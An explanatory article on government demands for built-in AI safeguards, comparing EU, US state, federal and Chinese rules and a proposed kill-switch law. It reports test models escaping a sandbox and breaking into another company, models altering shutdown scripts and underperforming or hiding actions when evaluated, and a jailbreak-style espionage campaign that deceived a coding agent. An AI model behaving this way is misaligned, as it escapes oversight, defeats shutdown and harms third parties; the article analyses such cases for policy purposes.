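# Government demands for safeguards built into AI models, and whether such safeguards can be guaranteed

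## What governments mean by built-in safeguards

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI model from causing harm. Some safeguards are inside the model and others are in the software around it. Since 2023, governments have pressed developers to supply them, chiefly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Legislators identify these models by computing power, cost or revenue. Officials mostly worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, and malicious use, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, for example in a cyberattack. Political leaders who call for "built-in" safeguards rarely specify where in the system they should go, even though a safeguard's position largely determines what it can stop and who can remove it.

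### From training data to servers

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that start out random. To train the model, a developer has it repeatedly predict the next word fragment in a text, and adjusts the weights after each guess to make the correct fragment more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, program and answer questions, but it will also continue almost any text, harmful or harmless. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. People or other models grade sample answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers that earn high grades more likely.

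Running the trained model is called inference. The user's request goes to a data centre, usually with standing instructions from the company that offers the service, and the chips there compute a reply one fragment at a time. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The model writes a command, and an ordinary program executes it, for example by searching the web, editing a file or making a payment. The program then returns the result to the model as new text, which the model uses to produce its next command. The model itself only outputs text, images or similar content. Its commands take effect only if the program executes them, so much safety engineering concerns that program rather than the model.

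Developers and operators can place a safeguard at any of these stages.

| Where it sits | What the developer or operator does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes material on, say, making nerve agents, so that the model never learns it | Later training on the missing material, or a user who supplies it in the request |
| Weights | Fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests | A jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), or more fine-tuning by anyone who holds the weights |
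| Filters around the model | Runs classifiers, programs that label an input or output as allowed or forbidden | Wording that the classifier mislabels, or running the model without the classifier |
| Permissions | Writes code that fixes which tools, files and accounts an agent can use, and which actions need a person's approval | A flaw in that code, or a permitted tool that can do more than its owner supposed |
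| Servers | Monitors use, bans customers, cuts network access, stops the machines | A copy of the weights on somebody else's machines |

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can use all of these safeguards together. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, comes with only the safeguards the developer created by changing the training data or the weights. Whoever downloads it decides whether to run a filter, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Legislators who want a safeguard that nobody can remove can therefore get closer to it with a hosted service than with an open-weight model.

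### Two dangers, two kinds of remedy

Definitions of loss of control vary. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reserves the term for a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The paper also reports a much wider definition from a bipartisan Senate bill of September 2025, which covers any system that acts against human instructions or outside its intended scope, whether or not someone could switch it off.

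A case from July 2026 falls between the two definitions. OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted internet access, when the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They went unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. This was loss of control under the senators' definition, but that is arguable under the think tank's, since the models did not escape their limits permanently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues allow for such degrees with a scale of warning levels. At level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research settings. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

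One example of malicious use is the espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations and got into a few. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent.

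The model in the espionage case did what its users told it to do, so it was not out of control in the sense above. A stop button would have been useless until somebody noticed the misuse. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions more faithfully is a sensible remedy for an agent that strays, but here it would, if anything, have made the model more useful to the spies. The Hugging Face break-in presents the opposite difficulty. It began in OpenAI's own test, so there was no criminal customer for a filter on customers' requests to detect, and no account to ban.

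Some measures help against both. An agent that cannot open a network connection cannot attack another company's computers, regardless of who initiated the attack, and a monitor can flag the use of stolen passwords without determining why the agent is using them. But such limits make agents less useful, because people buy them largely for work that requires network connections and passwords.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

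Officials were calling for safeguards before the incidents happened. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes these remarks. It was compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for international limits on AI and selects quotations that support that goal. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that AI should be safe throughout its design, development and use. They listed both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control among the risks, but took on no specific technical duties.

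At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level. These commitments went well beyond what was agreed at Bletchley, but they were voluntary, and each company was to set its own thresholds.

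After Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier models, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance (Fortune, 2026). On 17 July Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called on countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use", to keep AI "always under human control", and to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The measures he listed were laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, most of which work from outside the model. He also urged countries to encourage open source, but did not explain how this fits with permanent human control. The two are hard to reconcile if open source means releasing the weights of the most capable models,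 because monitoring and emergency response depend on knowing where a model is running.

Trump's public statements about AI guardrails changed considerably in the autumn. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Trump responded the next day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote him as conceding that "we can put guardrails" while blaming the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and stressing the race with China. A day later he dropped the concession, posting that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

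Trump took a milder tone in November, telling the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails". He was open to working on them with Democrats, so long as regulation did not leave the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). China has in fact had binding rules for public generative-AI services since August 2023. On 19 November, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

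It is less clear what Trump rejected in Shenzhen, because news reports quoted him differently. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quoted him as rejecting "any form of robust regulation", while *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), in Hürriyet Daily News, had "any form of globalist regulation". Rejecting robust regulation would rule out strong domestic law as well as international rules, whereas rejecting only globalist regulation would leave room for the guardrails of ten days earlier. At the same gathering, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On either wording, Trump had stopped describing the danger as a hoax but had not endorsed any particular duty for developers.

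### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of binding technical duties argue that voluntary promises have already failed to contain the models. Rep. Lieu's office points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would face criminal charges, and calls for mandatory standards, including a legal duty to be able to shut a model down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a five per cent chance of the worst outcome should make this a national security priority. Some firms that would bear the duties agree at least in part. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in September that no competitive pressure from within America "should justify recklessness".

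Opponents of such duties fear the cost, the loss of ground to rivals, or the power the state would gain. Trump has raised the first two objections, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them and claiming that only China is happy about efforts to restrain AI. His own record gives opponents grounds for the third. The administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and tried to label the company a security risk, ABC News reported, and Trump boasted of having stopped the firm from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. An official who can withhold or switch off a model for safety reasons can also do so for other reasons. Supporters of legislation can argue from the same episode that governments will intervene anyway and should do so under published rules.

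A third group thinks the model is the wrong place to regulate. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A polite email asking the recipient to open an attachment could be ordinary office work or the start of a fraud, depending on the attachment and the sender. They would put more of the defence where the harm would occur, in tools such as email scanners. The espionage campaign fits their argument well, since each task looked innocent by itself. The Hugging Face break-in fits it less well, because the trouble started with the system's own conduct during testing, before any customer was involved, and the developer was best placed to prevent it.

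### Guarantee and assurance

All sides talk of "ensuring" safety, which can mean either a guarantee or assurance. A guarantee is a proof that a stated property always holds under stated assumptions. Assurance is evidence, short of proof, that a property holds well enough.

A permission check can illustrate the first. Suppose an agent can act only through a short program that compares each command with a list of five permitted tools and discards everything else. An engineer may be able to prove that no command outside the list ever gets through, whatever text the model produces, because the proof depends on the short program and not on the model's behaviour. The proof assumes that the agent has no other route to the outside, that the operating system works as documented, and that nobody alters the list. It also does not cover harm the agent could do with the five permitted tools. The flaw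 through which OpenAI's models left their sandbox is the kind that breaks such an assumption, and a correct proof about the list would not have protected against it.

With present methods, testing can provide assurance that a model will refuse harmful requests, but not a guarantee. Nobody has an exact description of every harmful request, so testers try many requests and count the failures. Suppose they draw *n* requests at random from normal use and the safeguard holds every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence. Ten thousand requests without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of about 300 failures per million. That rate might be excellent for a safeguard against rude language but too high for one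 against help with a biological weapon. The calculation also overstates how reliable the safeguard is against an attacker, who doesn't draw requests at random but keeps looking for one that works.

Xi's demand that AI be "always under human control", read literally, requires a very broad guarantee. Zhang's demand for a stop button is narrower, and engineers can at least describe and test one. Much of the practical difficulty with mandates is turning broad demands like Xi's into testable ones like Zhang's.

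## What the laws and bills require

A legal duty to build in safeguards has six parts: who must obey it, what triggers it, which measure it demands, how well that measure must work, how a company shows it has complied, and what the penalties are for a breach. The American rule on car brakes specifies all six. Anyone who sells a new car must fit brakes that can stop it from 100 kilometres an hour within 70 metres and certify that they do, or face recalls and fines. AI rules are about as detailed on coverage, paperwork and penalties, but much less definite about the measure and how well it must work.

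Most of the laws and bills ask for a written risk framework and "appropriate" or "reasonable" measures, though "reasonable" appears mainly in drafts that failed. Few name a technical feature, and none demands a guarantee. Under the American state laws, companies are in practice held to whatever they have promised in their own frameworks.

### Laws, bills and requests

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the widest reach. Its Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and under the Act's original timetable the European Commission could start fining them in August 2026. The article is only a few lines long, and the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show another adequate way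 of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws.

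In Congress, the fullest proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the revised text had not been published by 29 November, so the details below come from the July text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

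President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is much less demanding. It asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. A CQ-Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax describes these reviews as voluntary.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

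The table compares the main instruments part by part. It includes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is guidance from a national standards committee.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act (July text) | US executive order | China's Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law; the Code is voluntary | Binding law, with later start dates in New York and Illinois | Bill in committee | Request | Guidance |
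| Who | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of frontier models (above 10²⁶ operations in California); most duties fall on those earning over $500 million a year | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Some frontier developers | Developers, service providers and users |
| Trigger | Putting a model on the EU market | Reaching the size threshold; releasing a model; an incident | The same | A planned release | The whole life of a system |
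| Measure | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Publish a risk framework and follow it | "write, implement, comply with" a risk framework | 30 days for federal review | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
| How well | Mitigations "appropriate", remaining risk "acceptable" | As well as the developer's own framework promises | Benefits must "outweigh" catastrophic risk | No standard | AI "always under human control" |
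| Proof | Evaluations and reports to the EU's AI Office | Public reports; Illinois adds a yearly audit | Yearly audit; licensed assessors for the largest firms | The review itself | State supervision, industry self-discipline, public scrutiny |
| Breach | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million a violation in California | Up to $1 million a violation, counted daily | Nothing | Nothing under the framework itself |

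### Who is covered, and when

Legislators base thresholds on computing power because it can be measured before anyone knows what a model can do. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A chip that sustains a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and forty thousand such chips would take about a month. The EU threshold is a tenth as high, but a model above it is only presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category. The provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

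The American laws and bills use financial thresholds to spare small firms. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that most duties in Illinois fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. California and New York use the same figure. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has three tiers. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases one. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years, must also have a risk framework and a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed assessor. A developer with high spending but modest revenue could therefore fall below the state threshold and still count as large under the federal bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praises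 this tiering in a statement, saying it "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates" and spares smaller innovators red tape.

Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds every two years, taking such advances into account. The official could only raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to change the number itself to cover a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations.

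The harm that a model might do also has to be very large. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given help that is not publicly available towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
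- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers both malicious use and loss of control, but only the worst cases of each. California's law uses the same figures for deaths and damage.

The bill separately lists "critical safety incidents" that a developer must report, normally within 72 hours. These include theft of the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would probably have had to report July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the bill sets no minimum damage for loss of control and makes no exception for testing. But the bill does not define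 loss of control, so a company that regained control after four days might argue in court that it had never legally lost it.

The reporting duty would probably not have covered the 2025 espionage campaign. Nobody stole the weights, the model was following its users' instructions, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggested damage near $1 billion. Such a high threshold covers few cases of the kind officials have seen, but it also keeps the duty from applying to every online fraud that involves a chatbot.

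### What a developer must do

The central duty in the American texts is to write a document and follow it. A large developer under the FRONTIER Act must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, a sentence that its sponsors took almost word for word from SB 53. In it, the developer explains how it does nine things. It has to explain how it:

- adopts widely accepted practices for reducing risk;
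- identifies the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be dangerous;
- tests each model against those thresholds;
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
- brings in third parties to assess the risk and the mitigations;
- updates the framework;
- protects unreleased weights from tampering and theft;
- detects and responds to incidents;
- makes its own staff follow the framework.

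Protecting model weights is the only item on the list that comes close to a technical requirement, and the developer still chooses the method. No item requires the developer to train a model to refuse requests, to filter requests or to restrict an agent's tools. A company could write a complete framework while relying entirely on filters or entirely on refusals.

California's list is similar, but it also directly requires developers to explain how they apply mitigations after testing and how they manage the risk that a model used internally will evade their oversight. The federal bill would address internal use mainly by requiring large developers to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks every three months. Reporting the risks does not itself reduce them, but the summary would cover models that have not been released to customers, which matters because the Hugging Face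 break-in began with internal testing.

Two provisions of the FRONTIER Act would let officials set more specific requirements later. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year, and those rules could in principle name particular safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and could base the restriction on whether the model has "specified safeguards or security measures." For example, the Secretary could allow a model to stay online only if it had a particular filter. Apart from such orders, the clearest technical demand in Congress is in the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

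The EU Code describes safeguards in more detail than the American texts. It lists four risks for signatories to address in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its examples of mitigations include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, fine-tuning a model to refuse, and opening access in stages. They also include techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, which is the closest any of these instruments comes to requiring a guarantee. But signatories can choose among these examples or use other mitigations, so no provider has to produce a mathematical proof about its model.

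A developer's legal duties change little when it releases a model's weights, even though the safeguards available to it change completely. Under the FRONTIER Act, the release may count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new public report with the results of any new risk assessment. The Act does not require safeguards that still work after a stranger fine-tunes the model. The Code is more demanding. It calls for mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", gives fine-tuning attacks as an example, and tells signatories to take account of how they distribute the model. It leaves the provider to argue how robust is sufficient and the AI Office to judge.

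### How well a safeguard must work

Legislators have retreated furthest on the standard of performance. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care". In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Under the enacted laws, a court would mainly ask whether the developer did what its own framework describes. A company breaks the law if it promises to filter requests about pathogens and then switches the filter off, but it may comply without a filter if it never promised one.

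This makes "reasonable" less important in frontier AI statutes than one might expect, but under American law someone who suffers harm can still sue for negligence, and the court will then ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for this in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. If a precaution costs *B*, and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *P*, then leaving it out is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*. The test covers each precaution separately.

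The FRONTIER Act would introduce a different standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected catastrophic loss is $10 billion, so it passes. Now suppose a filter costing $50 million would halve the chance of disaster. The filter would avert an expected $5 billion in losses, a hundred times its cost, so leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's test. Yet the model meets the bill's standard without the filter, and would do so even if the chance of disaster were 9 per cent.

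The bill does not require assessors to measure benefits and risks in money, and a regulator could weigh deaths more heavily than dollars. But any test that compares total benefit with total risk lets a developer leave more danger in place if its model is more useful. A fixed limit on risk would not allow this. The bill's defenders could reply that society already accepts cars and medicines on similar terms, and that a fixed limit might keep a cure for a common disease off the market because of a remote possibility of misuse. That is a fair argument for weighing benefits, but it does not explain why a cheap and effective precaution should be optional.

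It is also unclear what happens if a model fails the test. The bill sets fines for violations such as refusing an assessor access, missing a report or lying in one, but it does not list inadequate mitigation as a violation in itself. The developer must describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary's rules would have to state when corrective action is compulsory. If the danger is imminent, the case goes to the Secretary, who may issue an emergency order. If the danger is serious but slower, a critical report might not lead to a legal order to fix the problem, depending on how officials write the rules.

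In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the bill leaves the initial decision to release a dangerous model with a company that has a strong incentive to release it. ARI is an advocacy group that favours AI regulation. Carson is right about the first release, because the bill requires no government approval beforehand. Licensed assessors would review the judgement of the very large developers, but smaller ones would face only an audit of whether they had followed their frameworks.

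The EU Code also starts from the provider's own criteria but sets tighter conditions. A signatory must define in advance what level of each risk it will accept, build in a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable. The criteria go to the AI Office, which can challenge them before an accident has happened. The Code sets no common numerical limit, so two providers could lawfully accept different levels of the same risk.

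### Audits and fines

The Illinois audit checks a company against its "own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A developer that ran every test it had promised and recorded every result would pass even if the tests were too easy. The audit is still useful, because a voluntary promise is of little use if nobody can tell whether the company has kept it. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit nationally. It would bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bar developers from making payment depend on the result.

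A developer may redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the evidence it publishes, as long as it explains the redaction and sends officials the full text. This is reasonable because a detailed account of a filter helps people who want to get past it. But the public may then learn that a safeguard exists without learning how well it works.

Fines differ far more than duties do. Under the EU Act, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York's law caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years, $1 million is 0.01% of that. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure but counts each day as a separate violation, so a breach lasting a year could cost $365 million. The American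 texts set heavier penalties for defying direct orders than for breaching the written framework. Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Floor or ceiling

The FRONTIER Act's most disputed clause, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws such as those on negligence, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies. The bill does not say whether "new" means obligations added after the federal Act or any that go beyond it, which leaves room for dispute over SB 53 and the other existing state laws.

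The sponsors' June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, limited preemption to three years and protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A critic quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) still complained that it would turn a state floor into a federal ceiling. The July bill removed the time limit, and ARI pointed out that it also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Carson mainly objected that state duties would end at once, while the licensed assessors who were supposed to replace them would take years to set up.

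Trahan's revision of 19 November would reverse the effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would leave more protective state laws in force and override weaker ones "to create a federal floor". Rep. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair in November, has said he would reject a federal ceiling, and he is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also set a floor.

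A federal floor would help states that want to go further, but someone would have to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and the federal bill gives them 72 hours, so the federal deadline is stricter. If a state had a longer deadline but covered many more kinds of incident, it would be harder to tell which law was more protective. Courts might have to compare the laws provision by provision, and developers could meanwhile face a mixture of state and federal duties.

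Industry groups want to avoid that. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those numbers cover every kind of AI law, though, and the problem looks smaller for frontier safety alone. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three state laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audit, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they already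 amount to a national standard in practice because developers release the same models everywhere.

### China's framework

National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared in September. The committee sets cybersecurity standards and wrote the document with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework's stated aim is to build consensus on good practice. Chinese regulators impose binding duties through other instruments, such as the 2023 rules on public generative-AI services, so ignoring the framework does not in itself break the law. It may still matter a good deal to Chinese developers, because it shows which risks concern the regulator.

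Its fifth principle covers trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The committee singles out agents that act beyond their operators' control as a prominent risk. It then repeats, almost word for word, Xi Jinping's call in Shanghai for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", which is the most demanding standard in any of the instruments.

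The committee's list of risks gives reasons to doubt that anyone could meet the requirement. It says that judgements based on statistics cannot be absolutely reliable, which is part of its explanation of why models make things up. It also lists unreliable safety mechanisms as a risk, because training may fail to make a model follow its safety rules. It criticises closed models because the company designs the safeguards alone, outsiders struggle to audit them, users cannot adjust them, and they may be applied wrongly for the context of a request. Its concern with open models is that someone may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy once a fault is found. The committee describes this technical problem accurately, but does not explain how open models are compatible with permanent human control.

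The catalogue also lists behaviour that undermines a stop button. It says that some models, according to industry reports, have altered or disabled shutdown scripts after being ordered to stop. Others have deliberately performed worse, or hidden what they had done, when they detected that they were being evaluated. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and into outside systems to improve their test scores, which matches the Hugging Face case. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust. Western legislators are aware of the same incidents, but their statutes mostly treat them as events to report.

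The framework groups technical countermeasures by the source of the risk: flaws in the technology, misuse in applications, and wider effects on society. It also has separate guidelines for those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, and an appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of agents. It covers the software around the model as well as the model, listing agent risks such as stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. This part of the framework is more useful to an engineer than its principle on human control, because tighter permissions would help even if the model never improved, while better refusals would do little about a stolen credential.

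### Why legislators write loose standards

Legislators avoid naming technical features mainly because they expect the features to change. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke an assessor's licence if advances in technology made the assessor's methods obsolete, and to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. If a law required a particular type of filter, companies might have to maintain it long after attackers had learned to defeat it, and might be less willing to spend money on something better.

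Legislators also have no agreed test for whether a model will help build a weapon, because the result depends on how hard the testers try and which methods they think to try. The brake rule works because everyone can agree on what counts as stopping within 70 metres. A law that demanded certainty from AI developers would amount to a ban, because no developer could show that it had complied. Some critics of the industry would welcome a ban on the most capable models, but the sponsors of these bills do not say they want one.

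A duty to publish and follow a plan is also easier to defend, legally and politically, than an order to change the product. Trump's White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Matt Schruers, head of the trade association behind the $600 billion estimate, warned the same day that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge", as Broadband Breakfast reported. Such a duty also builds on what developers already do. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the companies promised to write safety frameworks with thresholds they chose themselves, and the state laws largely make that promise a legal obligation.

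Critics object that this lets companies set their own standard, and the state laws give them good reason to. Promising more exposes a developer to more legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to make the framework vague. A developer can also lower its standard later. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer can materially change its framework without permission, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days after the change. The nine required topics make it hard to omit a subject entirely, but a company can still address it badly.

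The best answer to the critics is that publishing the frameworks can raise standards. Regulators, insurers, customers and rival firms can compare them, and a court hearing a negligence claim can ask why one developer left out a precaution that the others had taken. The EU Code would add outside pressure through the AI Office, and the FRONTIER Act would add it through minimum requirements and licensed assessors. The strength of that pressure depends on whether those officials and assessors have the skill to judge when a safeguard is too weak and the authority to act. California's law gives nobody that role, since its attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its commitments but not for making weak ones.

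## The power to shut a model down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress (H.R. 9917), would require companies behind the largest AI services to keep a working means of stopping them, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use. A stop mechanism is easier to define than a safe model, because an inspector can trigger it and see whether the output stops. It is harder to tell whether a copy of the model is running somewhere else, or whether the model will interfere with the mechanism before anyone tries to use it.

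### What the bill would require

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If a chip that sustains a thousand trillion operations a second rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, a little above California's threshold. Computing tends to get cheaper, so larger models can fall below a dollar threshold over time unless officials lower it.

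The company must also run the system, offer it to third parties through a hosted service or programming interface, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' earnings. It is unclear whether a predecessor's earnings count toward a new model's total. If they do not, a model released in March 2027 would have no earnings for 2026, and the Act would not apply to it until 2028, after the months in which people understand it least. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could settle this, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

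A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The power to suspend accounts also applies to violations of the law or the terms of service, which makes it the most useful of the four against malicious use.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder steps for cases where there is credible evidence of a coming incident. A company might slow the model's output, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, or move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents this graduated response as one of the Act's main features, but the Act only requires CISA to consider it.

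The Secretary can use the emergency power once a "covered incident" has occurred. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order any action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company must obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

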